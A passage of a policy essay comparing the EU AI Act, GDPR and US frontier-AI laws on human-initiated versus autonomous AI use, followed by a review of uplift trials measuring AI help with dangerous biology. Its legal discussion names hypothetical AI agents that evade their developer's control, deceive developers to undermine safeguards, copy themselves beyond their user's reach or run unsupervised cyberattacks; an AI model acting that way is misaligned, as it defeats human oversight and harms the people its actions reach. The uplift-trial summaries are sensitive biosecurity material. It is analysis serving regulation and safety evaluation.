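The condition on improving completed work comes closest to brake assist, since both depend on a person having acted, but brake assist would fail it. The Commission thinks an improvement may clarify or refine a result but must not materially change it. Brake assist intervenes while the driver is still braking, and it is designed to change the result: it can shorten a 64-metre stop to 39 metres. The AI Act applies lighter rules to help that makes little difference, whereas vehicle regulators require brake assist to make a large difference and test whether it does.

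In the Commission's reading, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because it does not change what the system is for. It can help to show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot obtain the exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Commission also wants authorities to assess linked components together, so a developer could not split a hiring agent into several smaller tools and claim an exemption for each if together they influence who gets the job.

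A system that profiles people is never exempt, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. For example, software that checks a company's past hiring decisions for inconsistencies could be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

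A general-purpose AI system can be classed as high-risk because of how its provider describes it. If the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the system ranking job applicants. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models do not depend on this classification.

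### Who checks the claim, and from when

Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. They must enter the system in an EU database and document their assessment before it goes on sale. National authorities can ask for the assessment, order corrections, and penalize providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the Act, keeps both duties but no longer requires providers to summarise in the database entry why they consider the system exempt. An authority can still obtain the full reasoning on request, but a rejected job applicant who looks up the system will learn less.

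The same amendment, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement also covers the duty to document an exemption.

Systems already on the market before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling it unchanged. The effect may be limited, because few software companies leave a product unchanged for long.

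The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that adoption was planned for the end of the year.

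### A CV-screening tool under both laws

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. Software scores each CV against the job description and shows the recruiter the top 20. The recruiter reads those carefully and invites five people to an interview.

A person chose all five, but nobody read the other 380 CVs, so those applicants were rejected automatically. Losing the chance of a job is probably a significant effect. The GDPR's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The employer therefore needs one of the three exceptions. Consent is doubtful, since applicants may feel unable to refuse. The Working Party accepted that automated shortlisting might be necessary for a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications. But this employer could read the 380 CVs in 19 hours, at three minutes each.

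If the recruiter can open all 400 files but nearly always follows the ranking, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the score itself may be the decision. The argument is weaker if the employer runs the software itself, because the Court was partly concerned that splitting the work between two companies would leave loan applicants without an explanation. But the job applicant's prospects depend just as much on the score whether the employer or another company runs the software.

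Annex III of the AI Act expressly covers filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission classifies tools that rank candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can review and override the ranking. Scoring suitability is more than a procedural task and will normally involve profiling.

| What the software does | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
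| Organises CVs in a searchable database | Probably does not apply | Exempt |
| Scores CVs and hides the lowest | Applies | High-risk |
| Scores CVs, but the recruiter reads them all and often disagrees | Probably does not apply | High-risk |
| Helps a candidate improve their own CV | Does not apply | Not high-risk |

The recruiter's diligence can change the answer under the GDPR but not under the AI Act, partly because the two laws are applied at different times. A provider has to classify its product under the AI Act before selling it, when nobody knows how carefully each customer's staff will work. An authority applying the GDPR can look at what happened to an applicant.

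Human initiation does matter in the last row, where the Commission places the candidate's tool outside the high-risk category partly because the candidate starts and manages its use, outside the employer's control. That makes sense here because the person who starts the software also bears most of the consequences. When an employer starts the screening tool, the consequences fall on the applicants. The same reasoning would not excuse a chatbot that helps someone attack a third party.

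### Whether human oversight works

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do more harm than good. Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they gave people tasks that, according to research, people do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green argued that the rules then make flawed software look safe and let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer for failures.

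Later experiments on hiring support the point about ability. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. In an experiment led by Alexia Gaudeul at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Doctors showed a similar weakness when researchers planted errors in AI advice.

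However, the AI Act does not rely on human oversight alone. Providers must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and testing. Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Human reviewers also have uses that these experiments do not measure. An applicant whose CV the software misread needs someone with the power to correct the mistake, even if that person would be poor at spotting it among 400 other CVs.

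This reply is a reason to have a person available, but it is not evidence that routine review reduces errors. Suppose software judges 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 15. If the reviewer also overturns 2% of the 950 correct results, that adds 19 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 54. Whether oversight helps depends on both rates, so a regulator would have to measure both. Green similarly proposed that an agency wanting to rely on human oversight should first have to show evidence that it works.

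## Frontier AI laws that cover both assistance and autonomous conduct

The European rules on automated decisions mostly address harm to one person at a time, such as a job applicant whose CV no human read. California, New York and the European Union also have laws that address disasters involving the most capable general-purpose models. All three impose the same duties whether a model helps a person cause mass harm or causes it without human supervision.

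The two state laws generally cover both assistance and autonomous conduct, but cyberattacks are an exception, perhaps by accident. How closely a person supervised the model can affect whether a cyberattack counts under these laws.

### Which models California covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This total includes later training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve the model's reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is over the threshold.

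Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but the main ones apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Neither threshold depends on how people use the model, so a company cannot escape the law by selling its model only as a chatbot.

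### Three routes to a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

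- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The clause on weapons assistance applies no matter who starts the conversation, so it covers a chatbot that gives expert help to someone who asks how to make a nerve agent.

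The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). It doesn't exempt people's own projects. The exclusion works roughly like a measure of uplift, or how much the model helps beyond what other sources offer. Repeating a textbook recipe therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law. Working out why a particular user's attempt failed probably could, since no textbook contains that advice.

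Whether the clause on unsupervised conduct applies depends on what people do while the model is acting. Suppose a user tells an agent to recover a debt and goes to bed, and the agent breaks into a bank's computers. Nothing in the clause suggests that the user's opening instruction amounts to oversight. The case is harder if the user receives an hourly alert and has a stop button. The law does not define "meaningful", so a court would have to decide whether the alert and the button were enough to make the oversight meaningful.

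For cyberattacks, California treats assistance more lightly than autonomous action. The assistance clause lists four kinds of weapon but not cyberattacks, and the other clause covers cyberattacks only when no person meaningfully oversees them. Neither clause clearly applies if a chatbot writes malicious code that a criminal uses to cause $2 billion in damage, or if an agent carries out the attack under the criminal's close supervision.

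The legislature gave no reason for this difference. It may have worried that help with malicious code is hard to separate from help with ordinary programming. But its findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that prompted the law, so the gap may well be unintended.

The findings also explain why the definition has several parts. The legislature was concerned about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". In a malicious use, the model makes it easier for a person to cause harm they intend, while in a malfunction it does something nobody wanted. A person may have started the model in either case, so the distinction depends on what people intended.

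### The duties that follow

SB 53's duties cover catastrophic risk as a whole. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers learned in training and needed to run a copy). The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

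Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in that report. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These internal-use summaries are especially relevant to autonomous conduct because a company's staff may run an agent on the company's systems long before customers can use it.

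Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts as an incident. Theft of the weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer can count even if no harm results, if it does so to undermine the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke this and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

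These definitions leave out some serious events of both kinds. If an agent escaped its user's control and caused $10 million in damage without hurting anyone, the developer would usually not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer. The developer would also not have to report that a chatbot had helped plan a poisoning that the police prevented.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. *AISN #63*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

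A more basic weakness is that SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. Each company chooses its own thresholds and is legally required to follow them. A cautious framework therefore exposes a company to more possible violations than a vague one. In the law's defence, the legislature said its aim was transparency, and the attorney general can at least enforce a published promise.

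Little is publicly known about how the law has worked in its first year. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first annual summary, with anonymised figures, is due from January 2027.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of changes, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

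New York's original bill covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopts California's test for which models are covered. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the gap for cyberattacks.

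New York is stricter about enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, whereas California's limit is $1 million for each violation. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and help fund it, and the office can add reporting requirements. But the act has no whistleblower protections like those in SB 53.

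The RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to assert that another person or factor may be responsible for a harm. If an agent caused a disaster, the developer could point to the user who gave it the task. The user's role would not change the developer's duties before the disaster or excuse a missing incident report, because the penalties are for failing to publish, report or follow the framework.

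### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the two state laws, so a model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training run would already be well over the EU threshold.

The European Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a large one. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can use among the criteria for that decision, and the Commission says in its Q&A on the Act that these factors can be decisive. A smaller model's autonomy can therefore bring it under the stricter rules, though large models are not exempt merely because they lack autonomy.

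According to the same answers, the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover AI agents, which are not a separate category. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has sought outside help with testing their safety.

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice or show by other means that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), gives its main objective as improving the EU's internal market and promoting trustworthy AI that serves people.

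The Code names four categories of risk that need particular attention. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities among them. The fourth is harmful manipulation. Unlike SB 53, the Code treats cyberattacks as a separate category, which applies whether or not a human supervises the attack.

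Providers also consider autonomy when they estimate the size of each risk. The Commission points to several passages in the Code on a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. For example, a model that can find security flaws might pose a greater risk if it can also exploit them across thousands of computers without help. The provider would assess both abilities in the same procedure.

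Under the Code, providers send the EU's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
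| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Presumption above 10²⁵; designation possible below |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 or 5 days for the incidents above |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

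According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the Commission can enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's drafters said they had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the computation threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. The number of operations is a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can count them before anyone has used the model, when it can't yet know how users will divide the work between themselves and the model.

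### Developers' own thresholds

Because California and New York let developers choose the thresholds, their frameworks determine much of what the laws require in practice. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on a draft of the EU Code. *Safety and Security Framework* deals separately with cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

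OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to the language of brake assist. The April 2025 version calls a model's capability "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. A model that helps someone who already intends to make a poison is like brake assist, which adds force when a driver is already braking. Even so, a High capability requires safeguards before release, and a Critical one requires them during development too.

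The framework's biology thresholds cover both assistance and autonomous action. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It can reach Critical either by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or by using connected equipment to complete the whole process without human intervention.

For AI that improves AI, the framework does rank autonomy above assistance. A model reaches the High threshold when it is roughly as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant, while the Critical threshold includes fully automated research. This ranking makes sense because the main danger is that research could speed up beyond anyone's ability to supervise it, and the need for human researchers slows it down. With a biological weapon, a person's involvement may not slow the harm at all.

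### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress has considered several bills that would replace much of the state legislation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate what happens after a model's release.

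The forum warns that this boundary would be hard to apply. For instance, a state might require agents to ask for confirmation before spending a user's money. A company could add that step to its app, and the rule would then look like regulation of a released product. But if the company had to retrain the model to make it ask reliably, it could argue that the state was regulating development.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it unchanged. It wanted narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

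Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it as pending in committee in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the three routes to a catastrophe but changes the one on assistance. The help no longer has to be expert-level, only unavailable to the public, and the list of weapons now includes cyber weapons. These changes would close most of the gap in the state laws, although the meaning of "cyber weapon" could still cause disputes. Theft of the weights and loss of control would also count as incidents, even if nobody was hurt.

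The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Neither state has this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The power would apply equally to a chatbot giving out instructions for a weapon and an agent that nobody could stop.

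In exchange, states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the clause's targets. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI.

Senators were working on their own version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. They had not published a text, so it was unclear how the bill would treat assistance. One negotiator, Senator Ted Cruz, mentioned biological and nuclear threats, which suggests that the bill would still cover help with weapons.

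### One model, two products

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It sells a chat assistant that only answers in text, and an agent that can browse the web and run programs. Both products use the same model, which all three laws cover. The company needs one framework in California and, from January, in New York. In the EU, it needs one risk assessment for the model.

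Differences appear only with particular harms. The table assumes that each event causes enough damage to meet the legal threshold.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat assistant gives expert help with a pathogen | Covered as assistance | Covered as a weapons risk | Covered if the help is not publicly available |
| The chat assistant writes malicious code that a criminal uses | Not clearly covered | Covered as a cyber risk | Probably covered as help with a cyber weapon |
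| The agent carries out a cyberattack that nobody is watching | Covered as unsupervised conduct | Covered as a cyber risk | Covered as unsupervised conduct |
| The agent carries out a cyberattack while a criminal directs each step | Not clearly covered | Covered as a cyber risk | Probably covered as help with a cyber weapon |
| The agent copies itself to another computer and its user cannot stop it | Covered as evading control | Covered as loss of control | Covered as evading control |

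A person could have started the model in every row, so whether a person started it can't explain any of the differences. In the state laws, the result depends on the kind of harm and, for cyberattacks, on what people were doing during the attack.

### What an exemption for human-initiated use would remove

If California amended SB 53 to exclude harm from any use that a person had started, the clause on weapons assistance would lose almost all of its effect, because chatbots generally respond to people. The clause on unsupervised conduct would also lose most of its effect, since a person usually gives an agent its task. Even harm from an agent that evaded its user's control might be exempt if that user had switched it on.

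Narrowing the definition of catastrophic risk would also narrow the framework, the risk summaries in transparency reports, most incident reports and the law's protection for employees who warn of a danger to the public, because all of them depend on that definition. The quarterly summaries of internal use would have little left to cover, because a company's own staff start most of the work its models do. The company would still be a large frontier developer and would still have to publish a framework, but the framework could leave out biological weapons.

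A narrower exemption might cover only products that wait for a person before each step, which would include the chat assistant and exclude the agent. The company would save little if the agent used the same model, since it would have to test that model anyway. A company that sold only a chat assistant would save more, but the exemption would remove its tests for help with weapons.

There is a reasonable argument for some exemption for assistance, because people often use general-purpose tools for crimes and the law usually punishes the criminal rather than the toolmaker. But SB 53 already limits what it expects of developers by requiring a very large harm, a material contribution from the model and, for information, something the person could not easily have found elsewhere. Those limits protect the makers of ordinary tools without exempting the developer of a chatbot that helps a novice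 make a weapon.

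## Experiments on AI assistance with dangerous biology

The hardest case for a lighter rule on assistance is a person who asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen. The person starts the work, asks every question, decides what to do with the answers and can stop at any time, while the AI only strengthens the effort. Researchers have measured how much AI helps, mostly by giving volunteers harmless or purely written versions of the work.

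### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial gives two groups of people the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use an AI model. Researchers assign people at random, because those who would choose to use AI might also be more skilled or determined. Ideally, the graders do not know which group produced the work. Developers usually supply a version of the model without its normal safeguards, so that the trial measures what the model can do rather than how often it refuses.

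Researchers often report the result as a ratio between the groups. Suppose 8 of 80 people succeed with the internet alone and 16 of 80 succeed with AI as well. The success rates are 10% and 20%, so the ratio is 2. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval works on the natural logarithm of the ratio:

ln(2) ± 1.96 × √(1/16 − 1/80 + 1/8 − 1/80) = 0.69 ± 0.79

Converted back to a ratio of success rates, the interval runs from 0.9 to 4.4, so the trial is compatible with AI either quadrupling the success rate or slightly reducing it. With 800 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.6. Its width depends mostly on the number of successes, which makes dangerous skills hard to study because few novices succeed at them.

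A ratio also leaves out the starting point. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 40% to 80%, or from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

### The trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Anthropic ran a planning trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70. Every participant made critical errors.

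Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. The result for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but the company thought it too close to rule out that risk. It released the model with stricter safeguards against helping with weapons of mass destruction and called the decision precautionary.

The caution seems justified because the groups were small. Anthropic reported each average score as plus or minus 13 points but gave no interval for the ratio. If the 13 points are the standard deviation of individual scores, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.8 to 3.6, so the true ratio could easily be above 2.8.

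Anthropic itself described such trials as much weaker evidence than real-world results, because building a weapon takes materials, persistence and practical skill as well as a written plan.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested the practical skill directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used a harmless virus and worked on separate tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in laboratory safety and how to use AI models.

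One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the three | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.25 (about 0.97–1.60) |
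| A typical task, estimated from all five tasks | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The interval for growing cells comes from the approximation above. The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers built after seeing how few people had finished. Its interval is Bayesian, meaning it probably contains the true value.

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but nine successes in total are too few to show much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the success rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore can't show that AI gave no help, but it is better evidence against a very large effect, since the upper ends of both the first and last intervals are about 2.6.

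Some results also suggested that AI helped modestly. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and the group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. However, people who used AI more did not do better at that task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They steered the work throughout, so the models would clearly count as assistants under a law based on human initiation.

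### Why planning and bench work disagree

Trials done entirely on computers tend to find much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology questions and coding tasks. It reports that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The ratio of the accuracy rates is about 3.4, which is still a large effect. But AI brought no improvement on one test that required long written answers about virology.

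The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skills people learn by doing. A novice may follow correct written instructions and still handle the material badly. Hong and colleagues think demonstration may teach such skills better than text, which would explain the high rating for YouTube. They add that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If this explanation is right, planning trials exaggerate the danger from people without training.

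The other explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. Researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a task in which 12 people with AI succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, which suggested that most of them then failed at the practical stage. But only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the practical stage from 21% to as much as 41%.

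The reanalysis suggests that lack of practical skill is a smaller obstacle, at least for this task. The 41% describes only the group with AI, so it doesn't measure uplift, and the 29 people who got the planning right may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly written prompts better. If so, the same trial with current models could show a clearer benefit.

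Some scientists at SecureBio, including Mak, go further. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. Over half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which offers some support for this view. But only about one in fifteen completed all three core tasks, so the difficulty of a whole project may still stop many novices.

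Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be the best way to choose between these explanations. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months, because they take too long to fit between commercial releases. The Active Site results appeared in February 2026, half a year after the last session, and the models used in the trial are now well out of date.

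### What newer models add

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons experience. Participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 kinds of critical failure, each enough to ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group also did significantly better than 6 people with only the internet. Nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol. The system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, does not give a ratio or a confidence interval.

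Anthropic also had the model write five protocols as an agent, without a biologist. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the protocols biologists wrote with AI. The samples are small, but the result counts against a law that would treat the two uses differently. The model's knowledge of the procedure was much the same whether a person asked for it piece by piece or the model wrote the whole protocol.

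How the graders counted failures may also help reconcile the planning and laboratory results. A protocol with four critical failures is better than one with six, but both fail. Planning scores could therefore improve for years without more people completing the work, and completions could then rise quickly once the last few errors disappeared. This makes a low completion rate today a poor guide to how much the next model will help.

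In June 2026, Anthropic reported a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which five teams of three non-experts planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Participants' own ratings are weaker evidence than graded scores, especially because the Active Site volunteers became less convinced over time that AI was helping them.

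By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic sells the model, so it has reasons to play down such dangers, but it may also gain from making its product sound powerful. An outside trial would therefore be more convincing.

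Some newer evaluations have no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's model predicts the results of experiments, invents methods in computational biology and carries out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. These tests are quicker than trials with volunteers, but they do not measure how much the model helps a novice.

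Even a precise measure of uplift would not measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The smaller increase makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection, and some people could already do the work without AI.

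### The purpose that a tool amplifies

Category A brake assist may make each newton of force beyond its threshold up to five times as effective. Anthropic treats a fivefold improvement in plans for a biological weapon as a significant danger. The two numbers measure different things, but comparing them shows why the strictness of a rule should depend on what the help is for, and not just on how much help is given.

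A driver who brakes hard is nearly always reducing danger, though there are exceptions, such as when another car is close behind. Brake assist can strengthen only this one act, so it serves the same safe purpose, and regulators don't need to know why the driver pressed the pedal.

A system could detect urgency from how hard the driver presses the accelerator and add more power. As with brake assist, the driver would start it and could end it by releasing the pedal, so classifying systems by whether a human initiates them would put both in the same category. But the safety of amplifying an action depends on the action. In the Paris taxi crash, where the driver pressed the accelerator hard without realising it, this system would have made the car speed up even faster.

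Unlike brake assist, a general-purpose assistant can amplify many different acts. The same knowledge of viruses can help a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. In another of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5, six biologists each worked with an AI expert on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken about 72 working days without AI. This estimate is weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide, but help on anything like this scale would be very useful for protecting crops and alarming if an attacker had it.

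An assistant can also amplify a user's mistakes. The experts who tested Mythos Preview found that it tended to build on flawed ideas instead of challenging them. This tendency makes some attackers less likely to succeed, but it could also mislead an honest researcher.

Anthropic now separates users partly by purpose. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Carmakers, by contrast, have no reason to vet drivers before giving them brake assist.

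Vetting does not remove the problem, since a trained scientist may also do dangerous work. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists' chats with Claude about risky biological research. Gounder points out that no law required Anthropic to do this.

Most people who ask about biology have good reasons, so helping with the average request probably does more good than harm. That is a good argument against restricting most assistance. It is less persuasive for the few kinds of request where a single success could kill a great many people, because the benefits to other users would not prevent those deaths.

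### Search engines and textbooks amplify too

Search engines and textbooks also help whoever uses them, and nobody needs a licence to publish a microbiology textbook. If a chatbot only repeats information already available in libraries, it seems unfair to regulate it more strictly.

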